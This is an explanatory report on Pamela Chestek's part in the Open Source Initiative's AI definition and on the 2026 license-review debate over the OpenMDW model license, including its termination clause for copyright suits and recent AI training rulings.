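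Other critics doubted that the OSI should have written a definition at all. Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK but was speaking for herself, compared AI to "cloud" and "mobile", product categories that had not needed an open-source definition. She would have defined AI's components separately, and she thought lawmakers would not adopt a definition that kept changing. Meta, whose Llama models fail the definition, rejected it immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). About 20 organizations endorsed the definition at launch, including the Mozilla Foundation, the Eclipse Foundation and Bloomberg.

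### Chestek's part in the definition

The public record of Chestek's role is thin. The Open Source Initiative's minutes list her among the nine directors at the Raleigh meeting that adopted the definition. Piana moved the resolution, Hinds seconded it, and the minutes then read "All others approve". This wording implies that Chestek voted in favor, although the minutes do not give each director's vote or include any remarks by her on the resolution.

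At a board meeting before the vote, Chestek proposed approving several software licenses and Stefano Maffulli reported on the AI definition, according to the Open Source Initiative's minutes. The OSI's account of the drafting process mentions her podcast interview and the legal panel, both from 2022, but does not name her among the members of the four voting groups, the volunteers who tested the drafts or the participants in a later workshop on training data. She does not appear to have posted about the definition on the OSI's forum.

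Her clearest public comments came two days after the vote, when six directors took questions at the All Things Open conference. According to Brockmeier's report, she said "Nobody disagrees about the principles" and that the disagreement was about implementation. The OSI had tried to describe what a fully open implementation looked like at that moment. She expected that description to change but not the principles, and hoped people would agree once the industry was more stable. She called it a "wild experience" to do this work at the peak of a hype cycle, while governments were regulating the industry.

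Her distinction describes the dispute over training data fairly well. Sobrier and the OSI both want people to be able to study and modify AI systems but disagree about what that requires. It was an exaggeration, though, to say that nobody disputed the principles, because the first freedom allows use for any purpose and Contractor had told her in 2022 that releasing AI systems without restrictions was "unsustainable".

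At the same session, Chestek was asked about "open washing", when companies call a product open source though it is not. She said that shaming by the community was probably the most powerful remedy. She also said that a system whose license limits commercial use is "just not open source", whatever the developer said about its data. This agrees with her position in 2022. Carrez and Hinds made the arguments about cost and about which components to require, and these do not appear in Chestek's reported answers.

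### The definition in late 2026

The dispute continued after the vote. According to FOSS Force, some OSI members called a board election in early 2025 unfair after the OSI disqualified several candidates who opposed the definition. People also questioned the vote count. Some people believe the handling of the election led to Maffulli's resignation. Chestek's term ended in March 2025.

By October 2025, the OSI was preparing to revise the definition. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) describes a conference session on recommendations to the board for an updated version. Mozilla, whose foundation had endorsed version 1.0, published its own framework for openness in *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (August 2026). The OSI still treats published weights as less than open source in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026).

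In November 2026, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) announced in *Open Source AI Salons* that it had held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future. The OSI's website still listed version 1.0 on December 1, 2026, when it published *ATO 2026*.

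## The 2026 dispute over the OpenMDW license

On August 13, 2026, Michael Dolan, the Linux Foundation's senior vice president for legal and strategic programs, asked the OSI to approve version 1.1 of OpenMDW. Chestek, who had left the OSI board, joined the debate on the license-review list. She was open to approving version 1.0 if the drafters fixed one paragraph, but she opposed version 1.1.

### What the license grants

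OpenMDW covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, including their weights, and any related data, documentation and software the licensor chooses to provide under the license. It gives users permission to do anything with these materials under any copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights contained in them. Anyone who passes the materials on must include the license and keep the notices of origin. The license puts no conditions on a model's outputs.

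Dolan said that existing open-source licenses, written mainly for software, might not clearly grant rights in weights or data. Academic researchers had also struggled to work out which license to use for each part of a release, and wanted one license for the whole release.

The Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.0 with the PyTorch Foundation in 2025, and released version 1.1 on May 28, 2026. Dolan's submission listed 19 models from the chipmaker NVIDIA under version 1.1, along with models from Arcee AI and Poolside. ByteDance and IBM had used version 1.0. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, a post on the license's website, a blogger signing as cross (2026) counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers.

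Version 1.0 had a defensive termination clause for patent suits. Version 1.1, which followed comments from corporate legal teams, extended the clause to copyright suits and made no other substantive change. A user now loses all rights under the license by filing, maintaining or voluntarily joining a lawsuit against anyone that accuses the Model Materials of infringing a patent or copyright. The only exception is for a user who sues in response to a corresponding suit.

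### The duty to clear rights

OpenMDW provides the materials "as is", like most open-source licenses. It adds that the user is "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials, getting any permissions needed and investigating what the materials contain. Chestek objected on August 16 that this could be read as a duty. Under that reading, users would have to clear the rights in all the training data, which is generally impossible, especially if the developer has not disclosed the data.

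The license grants permission "subject to your compliance with this agreement", so a user who fails to meet an obligation could lose that permission. In Chestek's example, someone sues the licensor over what a user did with the model. To reduce its own liability, the licensor tells the user that the license has ended because the user never cleared the training data. The user might then lose an entire business for failing to do something impossible. Chestek would not tell anyone that such a license was acceptable, because of "the potential for termination at the licensor's whim".

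Dolan replied that the paragraph only allocates risk. It does not use words such as "you shall clear", and it joins its three items with "or", where a list of duties would use "and". The Apache License 2.0, a popular permissive license, also makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether using the work is appropriate.

Chestek asked why the paragraph was needed if the "as is" statement already served the same purpose. Lawyers interpret a contract so that every provision has some effect, so a redundant disclaimer is risky. She cited a drafting manual by Kenneth Adams that classifies "is responsible for" as language of obligation and advises against it because readers cannot tell whether it creates a duty. She suggested "It is recommended that you" instead.

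Dolan's reading is more natural, since no permissive license requires users to investigate everything before they start. But he conceded that Adams's point was "probably fair drafting criticism", and he offered to explain the intended meaning in the license's FAQ and to take a clarifying sentence to the drafters. He preferred guidance to a new text because models already released keep the license they came with. However, guidance from the Linux Foundation would not necessarily bind NVIDIA or any other licensor that wanted to argue for the harsher reading, so Chestek's rewording would protect future users better.

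### What a developer gives up by suing

Chestek's objection to the copyright clause does not depend on AI. She asked the list to consider a licensor that includes someone else's MIT-licensed package in its Model Materials and then breaks the MIT license. Dolan labeled the parties A and B. A releases model X under OpenMDW-1.1, and X includes code Y, which B wrote and released under MIT. Suppose A removes B's copyright notice, which MIT requires A to keep. B, who also uses X, sues A for infringing the copyright in Y.

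B still owns Y, and everyone with a copy can keep using it under MIT. B can sue for damages and for a court order to stop A from distributing X. B can complain and negotiate before suing without affecting the license, but on filing the suit, B loses the license to X, including any software and documentation that A supplied under it, even if A infringed on purpose. Dolan thought an exception for good-faith suits would be unworkable, because every plaintiff claims to be acting in good faith. He described B as giving up the license while the suit goes on, but the license text does not provide for B to get it back afterward.

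Chestek treated copyright differently from patents because copyright infringement requires copying, while a company can infringe a patent it has never heard of by inventing the same thing independently. A chose to copy B's code, yet the clause makes B, who did nothing wrong, give something up. She called this "antithetical to open source principles". She wrote that if A believes its use of the code is lawful, it should be willing to defend that use in court.

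Chestek at first overstated what B gives up. On August 24 she wrote that B "cannot bring a claim" and that the license gives A "blanket immunity". Dolan answered that B can sue, even for willful infringement, with every remedy available, and only has to stop using A's license to X. On August 26 Chestek agreed and apologized for mischaracterizing the legal effect. From then on she objected to B having to give up its license to X in order to sue.

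The distinction between patents and copyright is also less sharp than Chestek suggested. People can infringe copyright without knowing it. For example, a small team that builds on another company's model could pass on B's code without realizing it was there. Companies can also infringe patents knowingly. If she was right in 2022 that American copyright probably does not cover weights, B might not need A's copyright permission to keep running them in the United States. Under the clause, B would then mainly lose its rights to the accompanying software and documentation, and any patent license.

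Dolan defended the clause with the example of SCO, a company that claimed rights in the Linux kernel. SCO kept distributing Linux and offered to sell licenses to it while attacking it in court. Dolan, who worked at IBM during that litigation, said the clause would let a company like SCO sue but not keep its license. Chestek replied that a court can decide from the facts whether a plaintiff is acting unfairly, while the clause also applies to a developer who just wants to run the model. Dolan answered that open-source licenses have always used fixed rules, and that Apache's patent clause applies whether or not the plaintiff behaved well. He was right about the licenses, but SCO was demanding money from other people for the work it attacked, which a developer who only runs a model does not do.

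### Whether the clause favors proprietary models

In her August 26 message, Chestek also considered what would happen if OpenMDW became so popular that every model was either proprietary or under this license. A developer who wanted to keep a claim against an OpenMDW model would then have to use a proprietary model or give up AI altogether. She thought a license that pushed developers toward proprietary products was failing the open-source ecosystem. Her scenario is extreme, but OpenMDW's creators hope it will become the de facto standard for permissive licensing of open models, according to *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*.

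Dolan said that most proprietary licenses would be worse for the developer. NVIDIA's older model license ends if the user sues over copyright or patents, and Meta's Llama license ends if the user brings any intellectual property claim, including one about outputs. A developer could still choose a model under Apache or MIT. This answers much of Chestek's argument, although Dolan's examples are licenses for downloadable models, and he did not discuss the terms for closed models that customers use online.

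Josh Berkus, the former OSI license chair, pointed out that the clause covers only the model in the lawsuit. If 100 models used OpenMDW and he sued over number 37, he would lose his license to that one and keep the other 99, even those from the same company. He thought this would be a problem only if one model became as dominant as Linux, and even then no different from the problem with patent clauses, which the OSI has often approved. Around 2003, for example, a company that lost its license to the Apache web server could not have run a web business.

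Chestek's scenario therefore requires a model that is hard to replace, as well as a popular license. A model could be hard for an individual to replace even if it isn't for the market. Rob Landley, another list member, mentioned the authors covered by Anthropic's copyright settlement. If Anthropic's Claude had been under OpenMDW, he wrote, an author whose job required Claude might have had to choose between the job and the class action.

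Developers also have trouble finding out whether they have a claim. Kevin Fleming noted that people can't inspect a model for copying the way they can inspect source code. Moming Duan added that he would have to use a model to find out whether it contained his work. He would therefore have to accept the license before he knew what claims he might have.

Dolan's best argument for the clause was about small publishers, who may be unable to afford a lawsuit from a large copyright owner. He said he knew of one careful publisher that had decided against releasing a model for this reason. But he had also argued that a plaintiff loses little, because there are many other models to use. If so, the clause will seldom deter a film studio or news organization from suing a small publisher, though it may stop them from using the model while they sue.

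### Patent suits and copyright suits

Open-source licenses commonly penalize patent suits. Under the Mozilla Public License 2.0, a user who brings one loses both the copyright and patent licenses, according to Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI board member. He thought version 3 of the GPL worked the same way. David Rudin, another list member, cited agreements for technical specifications, dating back to 2009, under which a patent suit also ends the copyright license. Nobody had submitted those agreements to the OSI, however.

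Penalties for copyright suits are much rarer. Simon Phipps had seen no example in an OSI-approved license, and Chestek called the copyright trigger an anomaly. Dolan then found one in the OCLC Research Public License 2.0, which terminates if a user sues a contributor over the program for any intellectual property infringement. The OSI's approval of that license is weak evidence of what the open-source community accepts, since Dolan was unfamiliar with the license and suspected that most of the list was too. Fontana also noted that the OSI does not consider itself bound by past approvals.

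McCoy Smith pressed the opponents to explain why a patent suit could end a copyright license but a copyright suit could not. He argued that being sued for any reason makes it harder to use a work freely. He suspected that they objected because they believed AI models are full of infringement and the claims against them are valid. Berkus similarly thought the list would have approved an identical clause ten years earlier without much argument.

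Chestek answered that Smith was assuming the opposite, that there are no valid copyright claims. She also asked why the clause did not cover every kind of lawsuit, if the principle was that nobody should use a product while suing over it. Dolan had explained that the clause covers the suits that realistically happen, since a trade secret claim makes little sense once a company has published its materials, and only some countries have database rights. Chestek wrote that she did not really follow this answer.

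### Court rulings on training

To show that the law was unsettled, Chestek summarized the main rulings on August 31. She did not name the cases, but four of her descriptions match these:

- **Germany, *GEMA v. OpenAI*.** In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a music rights society. Chestek described the ruling as holding that training was infringement. More precisely, it concerned song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized and could reproduce.
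- **United Kingdom, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.** Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court also held that the model was not itself an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty later obtained permission to appeal on that point.
- **United States, *Bartz v. Anthropic*.** In June 2025 a judge held that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.
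- **United States, *Kadrey v. Meta*.** Two days later another judge ruled for Meta on training because the authors had not shown harm to the market for their books. Chestek said that later plaintiffs would have this evidence.

She also expected a decision "any day now" from an American appeals court on whether training violates open-source licenses. The case appears to be *Doe v. GitHub*, which programmers brought over the coding assistant Copilot. They rely on a law against removing information about a work's author and license, not on copyright infringement, so such a suit might not trigger OpenMDW's clause.

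Smith was waiting for a different appeal, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to train a search tool, and the trial judge rejected its fair use defense in February 2025. Chestek did not list the case, though it supports her view that the question is open. Smith also doubted that models retain much of any developer's code. He wrote that developers may end up with a claim only over the copies that companies made for training, and that such a claim would have nothing to do with the model's license.

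Chestek asked whether the clause would still seem reasonable if courts required developers to follow the licenses of the works they train on, a possibility she did not consider remote. Many more developers would then have good claims, and the clause would penalize them for pursuing those claims.

### Which standards apply to AI licenses

The OSI judges AI licenses against both the OSD and the OSAID, according to Smith, whom it described in November 2026 as one of its chairs. He said the evaluation is otherwise the same as for any license. Fontana did not want the OSI to classify OpenMDW as an AI license and apply a looser standard. OpenMDW's drafters meant it partly for software, and someone could use it for a program unrelated to AI. Fontana might have viewed a license for weights alone differently. Dolan agreed that the ordinary standard should apply.

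The OSAID applies to whole AI systems, so it is not obvious how to test a license against it. If a developer released only a model's weights under OpenMDW, the model would fail the OSAID even if the OSI had approved the license.

List members argued more about whether OpenMDW provides "software freedom", which the OSI requires in addition to the OSD. Dolan said that the OSD does not address what may trigger termination. He argued that his opponents wanted to change the rules, and that the OSI should apply any change only to future licenses. Fontana replied that the requirement was already in the published rules. The OSI had added it around 2019 because sophisticated submitters kept arguing that the OSI had to approve any license that violated no specific criterion.

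Smith wanted a test that the board could also apply to other licenses, and Chestek offered one on August 30. She defined software freedom as "the ability to do anything you want with the software". She would let a license add a few conditions if they indirectly help the shared stock of software grow, such as credit to authors, a copy of the license, warranty disclaimers and copyleft. She had seen licenses that formally met the OSD but were clearly designed to give one company superior rights. When Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's former executive director, argued that policy debates should stay out of the review, she replied that reviewers should always ask whether a license advances the interests of the open-source community.

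Chestek's test works well against a license that favors one company but is harder to apply to a clause that treats all licensors alike. Her examples leave out patent termination, which the OSI has approved many times. If patent termination passes her test because it discourages lawsuits and so encourages sharing, Dolan could defend copyright termination in the same way.

### The review since August

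On August 31 Carlo Piana, the former OSI board chair, suggested a compromise that would make termination proportionate to the lawsuit. If a user sued over a piece of software, the license for that software and the model it supports would end, but not the license for the documentation, training data or unrelated models. Fontana thought version 1.0 might be unobjectionable with such a change, though it would not settle whether a copyright suit should end a license at all. Dolan had already argued against splitting up a release, expecting plaintiffs to aim their complaints at whichever component they needed least.

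The Open Source Initiative (OSI) itself had encouraged the Linux Foundation to submit the license. In the OSI's September 16, 2026 newsletter, *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier*, executive director Duane O'Brien wrote that the OSI needed to learn whether its software licenses and processes would work for AI, and that this would be "messy".

The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) ends on August 31 without a decision on OpenMDW. Under the normal 60-day timetable, a decision was due around October 12 unless the license committee extended the debate. A search on December 6, 2026 found no announcement that the OSI had approved or rejected the license.
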